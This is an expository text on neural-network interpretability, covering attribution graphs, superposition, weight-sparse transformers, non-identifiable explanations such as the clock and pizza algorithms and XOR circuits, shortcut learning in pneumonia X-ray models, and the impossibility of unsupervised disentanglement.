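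For a given prompt, researchers fix the attention patterns and the factors that rescale the activations at their values in the original model. They also add a correction at each layer for whatever the items failed to reproduce. The replacement then matches the original exactly on that prompt, and the influence of one item on another can be calculated by multiplying and adding. Suppose an item in layer 3 has an activity of 2 and writes to the residual stream in layers 3 and 4. If, for each unit of that activity, an item in layer 5 receives 0.3 from the first contribution and 0.5 from the second, the influence is 2 × (0.3 + 0.5) = 1.6. Repeating this for every pair of active items gives a graph that leads from the words of the prompt to the predicted token. Researchers then remove the weak links, group similar items and interpret what remains.

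The corrections guarantee the exact match, which makes it less impressive. Without the corrections and the fixed attention patterns, the replacement for an 18-layer model gave the same most likely token as the original on only about half of the prompts. Because the attention patterns are fixed, the graph shows what information moved between positions but not why attention moved it. Each graph also covers only one prompt, so a person who understands one graph may know little about the next.

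A transcoder of this kind takes a lot of compute to train because it needs a separate set of output weights for every pair of layers it connects. Training one for Gemma-2-9B, an open model with 9 billion weights, took about 3,844 hours on high-end processors. Barez and colleagues could name only a few later studies that used the method, including a 2026 study of how models represent several languages.

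Other work from 2026 addresses some of these limits. Draye and colleagues finetuned a language model so that each attention head attended to only a few tokens, with little loss of performance. The resulting graphs had fewer intermediate steps and were easier to read. Wu and Barez found circuits for individual prompts in the original model, which avoids the approximation introduced by a replacement model. However, their circuits consist of the model's own components, which have no readable labels.

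### Whether superposition is to blame

The polysemantic units in language models do not prove that these models use superposition. Superposition produces polysemantic units, but they can also arise without it, as in the example of dogs and invoices, where both units are polysemantic even though two units are enough to represent two features separately.

Training can produce polysemantic units even when a network has at least as many units as features, according to a 2024 study by Lecomte and colleagues that Barez and colleagues cite. Such a network may mix its features because keeping them separate does not lower the loss.

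The success of sparse autoencoders is not decisive evidence of superposition either, because they can also find readable items where there is none. In the example of the dogs and invoices, a dictionary with two items could recover both features perfectly. More worryingly, readable items may sometimes reflect the text rather than the network. Texts about bridges resemble one another, so activations computed from them may cluster together whether or not the network uses the concept of a bridge. Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features extracted so far may be illusory or play no causal role.

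Some researchers doubt that features always exist as separate objects inside a network. Superposition still seems the best explanation for at least some of the mixing of meanings in single units, since language contains many rare topics and toy networks reliably store rare features this way. But it remains a hypothesis about large language models. Researchers cannot settle it by counting features, because they have no independent list of the features a model represents.

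### Training networks with fewer connections

Another approach is to train a network so that its units are easier to interpret. An early attempt used an activation function that made the units in a layer compete, so that one strongly active unit suppressed the others. This gave more units a single meaning, but the network also learned to carry mixtures of features at low strength in the suppressed units, and a later rescaling step amplified them again.

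Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, restricted the weights instead. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each update, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had very few connections. They then searched for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right kind of quotation mark to close a string. To switch off a component, they fixed it at its average activation. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. When they deleted a circuit and kept the rest of the network, the model did much worse on that circuit's task.

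The circuit for closing a string has nine connections and is small enough to describe in full. Near the input, one unit becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, single or double. Another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second to the end of the string. The network then closes the string with a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative. The circuit's main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, so a person could plausibly have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance.

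A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a later head compares the average with a threshold. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, because extra tokens lower the average. Two open brackets among ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, less than a single bracket in a short list. The model did fail on such lists, and correctly predicting an error nobody had seen makes their account of the circuit much more convincing. Dense models of similar ability failed on them too.

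These examples were among the easiest. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits for their apparent simplicity and spent about a day interpreting each by hand. In the circuits for more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units that also did other jobs. The level of sparsity can affect what researchers conclude about a circuit, so *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) varies it as an experimental factor. A network may also contain more than one circuit that could do the same job.

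Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether single weights have a describable role across all kinds of text, without choosing a task first. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 candidate rules for when the weight matters, such as "near a verb of speaking". To pass, a rule had to account for at least three quarters of the weight's effect, apply to no more than half of all positions, and keep working on new text.

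| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that held up |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense, trained on varied text | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, but even in the best model, no rule passed for 85% of the nonzero weights. A rule also shows only when a weight matters and doesn't explain what the weight does.

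Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of the same ability, both to train and to run. Making a model of fixed size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models reduce this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They do not expect sparse models to ever be as efficient as dense ones.

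They therefore also tried using a sparse model to study a dense one. They trained the two together with "bridges", simple maps that translate one model's activations into the other's. In the sparse model, they changed the signal for a double quotation mark to the signal for a single one, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

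## Why different internal computations can produce the same behaviour

Gao and colleagues' account of how a sparse model closes a string fits their evidence well, but another account might fit it equally well. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available data determine it uniquely under stated assumptions, apart from harmless differences. The term can apply to a network's weights or to an explanation of the network.

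The weights of the two-weight network from the first section are not identifiable, because the training data determine only their product. The network's output is v × max(0, wx), and the label in both training examples is 1.5 times the input, so any positive w fits them perfectly as long as vw = 1.5. For example, w and v could be 1 and 1.5, 3 and 0.5, or 0.01 and 150. All these networks multiply a positive input by 1.5 and turn a negative one into zero, so no test of inputs and outputs can tell them apart.

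The starting weights determine which pair gradient descent reaches. Starting from w = 0.5 and v = 1, training on the example with label 3 settles near w = 1.107 and v = 1.355. Swapping the starting values swaps the final ones. Weight decay would favour equal weights of about 1.22, because that pair has the smallest sum of squares.

Two units in a hidden layer can also swap positions, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, without changing the sums the next layer receives. Ten units can be ordered in 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 ways, and each ReLU unit can also be rescaled as in the two-weight network.

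These symmetries are harmless because they change only the numbering of the units and the scale of their activations. Each unit still responds to the same inputs. Doubling w and halving v is like recording a length in centimetres instead of metres and adjusting the later formulas to match. Some networks have only symmetries of this kind. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a class of networks in which the function determines the weights, apart from a choice of axes at each unit.

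### Agreement on the data and disagreement elsewhere

Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. This is called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. If such models behave differently on new inputs, the task is underspecified, meaning that the data and the training procedure do not determine how a model will behave on those inputs. The two perceptrons trained on the same examples in different orders were a small example of this.

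Underspecification can also come from a weight that training never changes. Suppose the two-weight network has an extra hidden unit, max(0, −x), with outgoing weight u. Both training inputs are positive, so this unit is always off, the slope for u is zero, and u keeps its random starting value. Runs that start with u = 0.3 and u = −0.8 can reach exactly the same loss, but for the input −10 they output 3 and −8. Test data with only positive inputs would not reveal the difference.

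*Math for AI safety* explains that in larger networks, several algorithms may fit the training data equally well, and the one that training happens to find determines how the network treats unfamiliar inputs. A tester can discover this kind of difference by trying the right inputs, but not when two networks give the same output for every input and differ only in how they compute it.

### The clock and the pizza

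Modular addition has finitely many inputs, so researchers can check them all. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59, which gives 3,481 possible pairs of inputs. Some appeared to use the rotation method that Nanda and colleagues had found, which the paper calls the clock, and others appeared to use a different method, which it calls the pizza.

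Both methods place the numbers on a circle. The clock multiplies sines and cosines to add the two angles, while the pizza averages the two points. An ordinary clock face, with 30 degrees per hour, is enough to show how the pizza computes 10 + 3 = 1:

1. The embedding supplies a point for each number, (0.5, −0.866) for 10 and (0, 1) for 3.
2. The network averages them to get (0.250, 0.067). This midpoint lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees, which is half the angle of the answer.
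3. Absolute values roughly double the angle. The network computes |0.250| − |0.067| = 0.183 and (|0.250 + 0.067| − |0.250 − 0.067|)/√2 = 0.095. The point (0.183, 0.095) lies at about 27 degrees.
4. The network takes the dot product of this point with the point for each possible answer. The answer 1, at 30 degrees, scores 0.206, against 0.183 for 12 and 0.174 for 2.

6 + 7 also equals 1 modulo 12, but its midpoint lies in the opposite direction, at 195 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 390 degrees, which is the same as 30. Zhong and colleagues present this as a simple version of the method, and their trained networks use a longer combination of absolute values. Two ReLUs can compute an absolute value, whereas the clock needs multiplication, which attention can supply.

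The pizza method works poorly when the two numbers are on opposite sides of the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. With 59 marks, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite ones give a weak signal, so the network combines several circles with different spacings.

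Zhong and colleagues used these differences to tell the methods apart. The pizza depends only on the sum of the two points, so a small change to either point affects the output in the same way, whereas in the clock the effect of changing one point depends on the other. Gradient symmetricity is 1 if changing either point always has the same effect. The pizza's score for the correct answer also depends on how far apart the two numbers are. Distance irrelevance measures how much that score varies among sums with the same gap between the numbers, relative to how much it varies overall, so a low value suggests the pizza.

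| Measurement | Pizza network | Clock network |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 0.99 | 0.33 |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles kept | 91.4% | 100% |

The pizza network had constant attention, which gives both numbers the same weight, while the clock network had ordinary attention. When Zhong and colleagues varied the mix of the two kinds of attention, the networks switched fairly abruptly from one method to the other. Some networks seemed to combine both methods. Only about a third of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles.

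Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, dispute that the clock and the pizza are separate algorithms. They grouped all the hidden units that share a frequency and analysed the sums that enter the units' ReLUs. In the two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation in these sums. Plotted in those dimensions, the sums filled a disc, the pattern produced by adding two points on a circle. The supposed clock network therefore also contained the midpoints that the pizza algorithm uses. After training hundreds more networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the pure clock does not arise naturally.

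Their own measurements still show a large difference in gradient symmetricity between the two architectures. They also found that, with ordinary attention, some units respond partly to the sum of the two numbers, which requires some multiplication. The networks now look more like variants of one method than two unrelated methods.

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a description that covers both variants. It is based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets people find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each frequency in the network similarly narrows the answer to a group of candidates, but candidates can belong to a group to different degrees. The correct answer is the one that fits all the groups best.

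### Counting the explanations of a tiny network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the usual tests single out one explanation of a network. Their main example is XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One algorithm for XOR checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, and outputs 1 if either is true. The two algorithms always give the same output but use different intermediate steps.

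Méloux and colleagues studied a network with two hidden layers of three units each, small enough for a program to try every circuit. They first looked for circuits that compute XOR perfectly when the rest of the network is removed, and found 85. They then tried to match each unit in a circuit to a logic gate, such as AND or OR, whose output agreed with the unit's activations. On average, each circuit had about 536 interpretations that fit.

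They also worked in the other direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for units that could carry the intermediate values. A match counted only if replacing the units' activations with those from another input changed the network's output exactly as the corresponding replacement would change the algorithm's output. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

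As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, even though the search skipped the largest circuits. No network had exactly one interpretation. In a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

XOR has only four combinations of inputs, apart from the noise that Méloux and colleagues added, so a unit's activations give little information about what it computes. Richer tasks might rule out more interpretations, and training one network on several logic gates at once did reduce the number, up to about four gates. Preferring smaller circuits still left more than one possible circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring an explanation to account for all of the network's internal states and to justify whatever it leaves out, but they are not sure that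 even this would make explanations unique.

### Rival circuits in language models

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) looked for different circuits that do the same task in the 2019 language model GPT-2. The task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went out, John gave the keys to" with the right name. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared only 96, but each chose the right name every time when it ran alone.

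When Chen and colleagues removed the smaller circuit and ran the rest of GPT-2, accuracy was only 46%, although 1,193 of the larger circuit's connections remained. The 96 missing connections may be essential to the larger circuit, or the larger circuit may work only when most of the network is off. In that case, the search found a way GPT-2 could do the task, but not necessarily the way it normally does.

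Circuits with different connections may also carry out the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences from five language models, using sets of common and rare tokens. The circuits looked specialised, but connections found with one set of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a shared core recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The paper's tests can also detect distinct mechanisms, as they did in small networks trained to use two separate rules.

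Other work has found less agreement. The circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) were not functionally interchangeable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that searching with a different but equivalent set of examples can produce a substantially different circuit. Part of the variation may come from the task itself. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) provides evidence that a model can use several mechanisms within one task, and recommends grouping similar examples before searching for circuits.

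### Whether any of them is the explanation

These results suggest an argument against the claim to have found the explanation of a network's behaviour:

1. Several incompatible explanations of the behaviour pass the accepted tests.
2. If several incompatible explanations pass, the evidence does not favour any one of them.
3. Something is the explanation only if the evidence favours it over its rivals.
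4. Therefore none of them is the explanation.

Premise 3 is too strong, because something can be true even if no one can show it. For example, one of two twins may have robbed a bank even if a jury cannot tell which. The argument still supports the weaker conclusion that passing the tests does not justify calling an explanation the only correct one.

Better experiments might reduce the number of competing explanations in premise 1. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) requires a network and an algorithm to behave alike both in normal use and when someone changes their internal states. This requirement can distinguish the two XOR algorithms. With x = 1 and y = 0, switching on "both are 1" changes one algorithm's output to 0, while switching on "y without x" leaves the other's output at 1. But the 159 matches in the XOR network had already passed tests with interventions like these.

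Different interventions can also lead to different conclusions about the same units. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 hidden units in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random units had almost no effect. Replacing the selected units' activations with those from other capital questions also had almost no effect, because these units have nearly the same activations for every question. The model depends on them, but they apparently carry no information about which city is correct.

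Yavuz also used questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through its hero, Simba, to the villain, Scar. Copying the activations of 12 units from a question about the film's main character shifted the model's preferred answer from Scar to Simba. This kind of shift occurred in 28 cases across three models. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12, and in 17 of the 28 cases found two subsets with no units in common that could each cause the shift.

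An intervention also requires a way to translate the network's activations into the algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the translation can be arbitrarily complex. In their experiments, even untrained language models perfectly matched an algorithm for the name task. Allowing only linear translations avoids this problem but assumes the network stores the variables as directions.

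Premise 1 also fails if the explanations are compatible. The clock and pizza algorithms can both implement the same more abstract algorithm based on remainders, much as two programmers can write the same sorting method in different languages. Two explanations may also be parts of a fuller one. For example, a network with two groups of units that can each produce an answer may have two mechanisms. Neither point removes the difficulty in the XOR experiments, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same kind, at the same level of detail.

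Another response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation may be good enough if it helps people predict or control the network. This works as long as the competing explanations agree on what the user needs to know. Someone who only wants correct sums can ignore the difference between the clock and the pizza, but someone who plans to remove all but one of the circles needs to know which one the network uses. With one circle left, a pizza network fails on numbers a certain distance apart, while a clock network's accuracy does not depend on the distance.

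### Whether separately trained networks converge

The universality hypothesis predicts that networks trained separately on similar tasks will develop similar features and circuits, rather than solve those tasks in unrelated ways. Huh and colleagues proposed a broader idea, the Platonic representation hypothesis, in 2024. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) describes it as the claim that images and texts are partial views of the same reality, and that as models of both kinds improve, they come to represent that reality in the same way.

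Researchers test this by comparing which items each model places close together. Suppose a vision model places a picture of a tractor nearest to pictures of a plough, a field and a barn, while a language model places the picture's caption nearest to the captions for the plough, the barn and a cow. The models share two of three neighbours. Rotating all of a model's vectors together, which is one of the harmless symmetries, does not change this overlap. Huh and colleagues found that more capable models shared more neighbours.

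Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that similarity scores can rise just because networks become wider or deeper. When they corrected for this, using shuffled data to estimate the scores expected by chance, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared. Models still agreed on which items were close neighbours, but not on the distances between them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) cautions that this contrast is hard to interpret, because the measures of neighbours and of overall geometry differ in what they compare as well as in scale. According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), researchers do not agree on what the models are converging to.

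Convergence is also less clear for fine detail, such as the dictionary items that sparse autoencoders learn when trained with different seeds. In the largest dictionary that *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) compared across seeds, only about 54% of the items had a match. Even networks with very similar representations may use them differently. The clock and pizza networks both place numbers on circles, and the dispute is about what they do next.

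*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity scores cannot determine what a representation is about. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. If a hidden unit responds to dogs and also, in poor light, to foxes, it might represent dogs and sometimes be wrong, or represent "dog or fox in poor light" and always be right. Two networks could place exactly the same pictures close together, and this would be consistent with either interpretation.

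## What labels fix inside a network, and what they leave open

The output of a dog classifier has an agreed meaning, because people labelled the training photographs and the loss measures how far the output departs from their labels. This may make a network trained with labels seem easier to interpret than one trained without them, although a hidden unit that responds to dogs, and to foxes in poor light, has no agreed meaning.

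Labels give a supervised network's outputs a meaning, in the sense that people can check whether an output is right. But nobody has specified what the network's third hidden unit should be, just as nobody has specified what the third number in an autoencoder's code should be, so nobody can call either one wrong. The hidden unit affects the loss only through the output, and any activations that lead to the same outputs give the same loss.

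### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

Even a network's output can mean something different from its label. In shortcut learning, a network relies on a cue that goes with the label in the training data but is not what people meant by the label. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) describes models that had to predict the quality of sheet metal from sensor data but relied on production speed, which was irrelevant, instead of the forces applied to the metal.

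*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai and Indiana University. The labels marked pneumonia on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana images.

The AUC is the chance that a random image with pneumonia gets a higher score than a random image without it, so guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on the Indiana images. Its AUC was 0.805 on the Mount Sinai test images alone and 0.733 on the NIH ones alone. The higher AUC on the mixture must come from pairs with one image from each hospital, and a network can order most of those correctly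 just by recognising the hospital.

About 91% of the pneumonia images in the pool came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the others came from NIH. A rule using only the hospital could give every Mount Sinai image one high score and every NIH image one low score. Across all pairs of one image with pneumonia and one without, this rule would rank the pneumonia image higher in about 73% and tie in about 25%. Counting each tie as half gives an AUC of about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for this rule on their test images.

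They then tested whether a separate network could identify the hospital from the image, and it did so for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. Heatmaps of its decisions highlighted the metal token that technicians place in the corner to mark left or right, but most other regions could also be used to identify the hospital. These results show that the cue was available to the pneumonia network, but they don't establish that the network used it.

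Zech and colleagues changed the training data by drawing five groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. The groups had the same overall rate of pneumonia but different rates at the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
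| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The network did about equally well at every hospital when knowing which hospital an image came from did not help predict its label. When it did help, performance rose at the two hospitals that supplied the training images and fell at the unfamiliar one. Accuracy on held-out data had not revealed the problem because those images came from the same two hospitals, where the source of an image still helped predict its label.

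The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of its images showed pneumonia. The pneumonia label also had slightly different meanings across the training data. At Mount Sinai, a program marked an image as positive if the radiologist's report mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, swapped the left-right markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19, and a classifier's output shifted more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. The study's classifiers lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals. Even a test at a new hospital can miss a shortcut, though, because some cues, such as the patient's sex or position, may correlate with the disease there too.

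### Why the label does not choose the cue

If two cues predict the label equally well, the labels don't determine which one a network uses. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, trained networks on data in which several cues predicted the label equally well, and the networks still relied on some cues more than others. Scimeca and colleagues argue that networks favour simpler cues, those with a short description, because solutions based on them take up more of the space of possible weights, so training is more likely to end at one. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a cue predicts the label from how available it is to the network, and its theoretical analysis suggests that some bias towards shortcuts is inevitable in nonlinear networks.

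Training without labels does not remove the problem. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) examined which parts of two pictures made a network treat them as similar. They tested SimCLR and Barlow Twins, networks that learn by matching altered views of an image. The networks' similarity scores for pictures of fish depended on the people in the pictures and hardly at all on the fish. Kauffmann and colleagues attribute this to the random cropping used to make the views, because a person near the centre appears in most crops, which is enough to match them.

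A classifier built on SimCLR identified fish species with 82.2% accuracy, but with only 78.6% accuracy on a balanced set of pictures that all contained people. With Barlow Twins in place of SimCLR, accuracy fell from 83.1% to 75.6%. CLIP learns by matching pictures to their captions. Its similarity scores for garbage trucks depended partly on a logo in the corner of the picture, and its accuracy on trucks fell from 85.0% to 80.5% when every image had a logo. A supervised network used for comparison was generally more stable.

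This is some evidence in favour of labels, but it comes from a few tasks. A shortcut learned without labels can do more practical harm in one respect, because developers build many classifiers on the same pretrained network, and each can inherit the shortcut.

### Two causes that no amount of data can separate

Shortcuts concern which information a network uses. How the network divides that information among its units is a separate problem, which can be stated exactly for unsupervised training.

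Suppose a program draws pictures of discs using two independent numbers per picture, z<sub>1</sub> for size and z<sub>2</sub> for brightness. Each number follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. A network receives only the pictures and has to recover the two numbers behind each one.

Now define two other numbers by turning the axes through 45 degrees:

u<sub>1</sub> = (z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>)/√2 and u<sub>2</sub> = (z<sub>2</sub> − z<sub>1</sub>)/√2

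A disc with z<sub>1</sub> = 1 and z<sub>2</sub> = 1 has u<sub>1</sub> = 1.41 and u<sub>2</sub> = 0. Both new numbers are Gaussian with mean 0, and each has variance ½ + ½ = 1. Their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0, which for jointly Gaussian numbers means that they are independent. In short, u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> have exactly the same distribution as z<sub>1</sub> and z<sub>2</sub>. The same is true for any other angle, because the joint density is

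p(z<sub>1</sub>, z<sub>2</sub>) = (1/2π) e<sup>−(z<sub>1</sub>² + z<sub>2</sub>²)/2</sup>

It depends only on the distance from the origin, and a rotation does not change distances.

A second program could pick u<sub>1</sub> and u<sub>2</sub> at random, rotate them back and then draw the disc. It would produce the same pictures as the first program, each just as often, but its two causes would be "large and bright" and "bright but small". Even a billion pictures would fit both programs equally well, so the causes are not identifiable from the pictures. Unlike swapping two units, this rotation makes the network harder to interpret, because a unit that should have represented size now mixes size with brightness.

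### The impossibility theorem

Researchers call a representation disentangled if each of its numbers follows one cause and ignores the others. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the trouble with the discs is general. Take two or more causes whose joint density is the product of their separate densities, so that they are independent. Then there are infinitely many one-to-one functions f with two properties:

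- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z.
- Every component of f(z) changes with every component of z, almost everywhere.

The data alone do not determine whether z or f(z) produced them. If a representation learned from the data alone is disentangled with respect to one, it is entangled with respect to the other.

The theorem also applies to causes that are not Gaussian. If the two causes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, we can stretch each one into a Gaussian, rotate the pair by 45 degrees, and squeeze the results back. The values 0.84 and 0.84 become roughly 1 and 1, then 1.41 and 0, and finally 0.92 and 0.5. Rotation alone would fail, because it would turn the square of possible values into a diamond.

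The theorem assumes that the causes are independent, that the method has only separate observations to work with, and that nothing restricts the functions that could have produced them. Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for causes that are not independent. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) contrasts the theorem with supervised learning, where even a simple method that copies the label of the nearest examples approaches the right answer as the data grow without limit.

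Disentangling may still work in practice. Every learning system has an inductive bias, meaning a tendency to learn certain kinds of function over others that fit the data equally well. If that bias suits the way the data arose, the system may find the original causes. The theorem shows only that success would depend on this match and not on the data alone.

### More than 12,000 attempts

Locatello and colleagues tested the inductive biases of existing methods by training six kinds of variational autoencoder on seven collections of images whose true causes were known. A variational autoencoder encodes each input as a range of possible codes and keeps the codes close to a chosen distribution. Each method added some pressure for the numbers in a code to be independent of one another. They trained each method on each collection with six strengths of that pressure and 50 random seeds per strength,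 which produced 12,600 models.

On average, the choice of method explained only 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores. Method and strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. A poor setting often scored higher than a good one because of a lucky seed. Poor optimisation alone doesn't explain the failure, since the methods had largely made the sampled code numbers uncorrelated.

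A developer could still train many models and keep the best, but would need a way to recognise it. Locatello and colleagues found no measure computed without labels, such as the reconstruction error, that reliably identified disentangled models. Reusing good settings from elsewhere did not help much either. Settings chosen using one image collection and one disentanglement score did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time when only the random seed changed. When both the collection and the score changed, the figure fell to 54.9%, which is close to chance. Computing these scores requires knowing the true causes, so choosing a model by them still requires supervision.

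### Information that narrows the choice

A video of the discs can identify the original axes even though separate pictures cannot. Suppose the size changes slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 between one frame and the next, while the brightness flickers, with a correlation of 0.1. Size in one frame is unrelated to brightness in the next. But the correlation between u<sub>1</sub> in one frame and u<sub>2</sub> in the next is (0.1 − 0.9)/2 = −0.4, so the rotated causes are not independent over time. This correlation disappears only on the original axes, though the two causes may still be swapped or have their signs reversed. If size and brightness changed at the same rate, the two terms would cancel and the video would not help.

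This works for a rotation. The conditions are stricter when an arbitrary nonlinear function turns causes into data, which is the case studied in nonlinear independent component analysis (nonlinear ICA). In *Nonlinear ICA Using Auxiliary Variables and Generalized Contrastive Learning* (2018), Hyvärinen, Sasaki and Turner attach an extra variable to each observation, such as the time or the recent past, and train a network to tell the real pairs from pairs in which the extra variable has been shuffled. According to *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020), these methods all assume that the causes are independent of one another once the extra variable is known.

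The results differ in how much they leave undetermined:

| Extra information or assumption | What can still differ |
|---|---|
| Time order, with strong enough dependence over time and causes that are not too Gaussian | The order and sign of the causes, and a separate rescaling of each |
| Causes whose statistics change over time | A linear mixture of separate functions of the causes |
| Paired views of the same thing | A linear transformation of the causes |
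| Class labels | A linear transformation of the causes |
| Sparse influence of the causes on the data | The order of the causes, and a separate function of each |

The first row comes from *Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (2023) and the last row from *On the Identifiability of Nonlinear ICA* (2022), whose result needs no extra variable. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) lists more combinations. Each result holds only under its own technical conditions, few of which can be checked on natural images.

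*Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (Reizinger, Bizeul and colleagues, 2024) assumes that the causes of an image form a point on a sphere. Each class has a centre on the sphere, and its examples scatter around that centre in the same way for every class. There must be enough classes, well spread out, and different causes must always produce different images. If a network trained on labels then reaches the lowest possible loss, its activations just before the final layer equal the true causes up to a linear transformation.

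A rotation is a linear transformation, so this guarantee does not give any single unit a meaning. For the discs, one hidden unit could compute 0.8 × size + 0.6 × brightness and another 0.8 × brightness − 0.6 × size. Neither unit represents size alone, but 0.8 times the first minus 0.6 times the second equals size. A linear probe could therefore recover size, provided that someone had measured the sizes of some discs to train it.

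The labels in Reizinger and colleagues' theorem do not have to mean anything to people, as long as they group the images in the way the theorem assumes. The theorem was first proved for a self-supervised method that treats every training image as its own class and gives altered copies of the image the same label, and ordinary classification is a special case.

### Counting readable units

The theory does not favour either kind of training, so the two have to be compared on actual networks. Bau, Zhou and colleagues made an early comparison in *Network Dissection* (2017). They collected images in which people had outlined 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, textures and colours. For each unit, they marked the places where its activation was in its top 0.5%, then divided the area where these places overlapped a concept by the total area covered by either. If a unit marks 100 pixels, dogs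 cover 300 and the two overlap in 40, the score is 40/360, or 0.11. They counted any score above 0.04 as a match, and measured each layer by how many different concepts had at least one matching unit.

All the networks in this comparison used AlexNet, an image-classification architecture, or a close variant. The one trained on labelled scenes had detectors for the most concepts. Self-supervised networks, trained on tasks such as solving jigsaw puzzles or predicting sounds, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. A network trained to colour black-and-white pictures had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because its input had no colour. Bau and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the training task requires.

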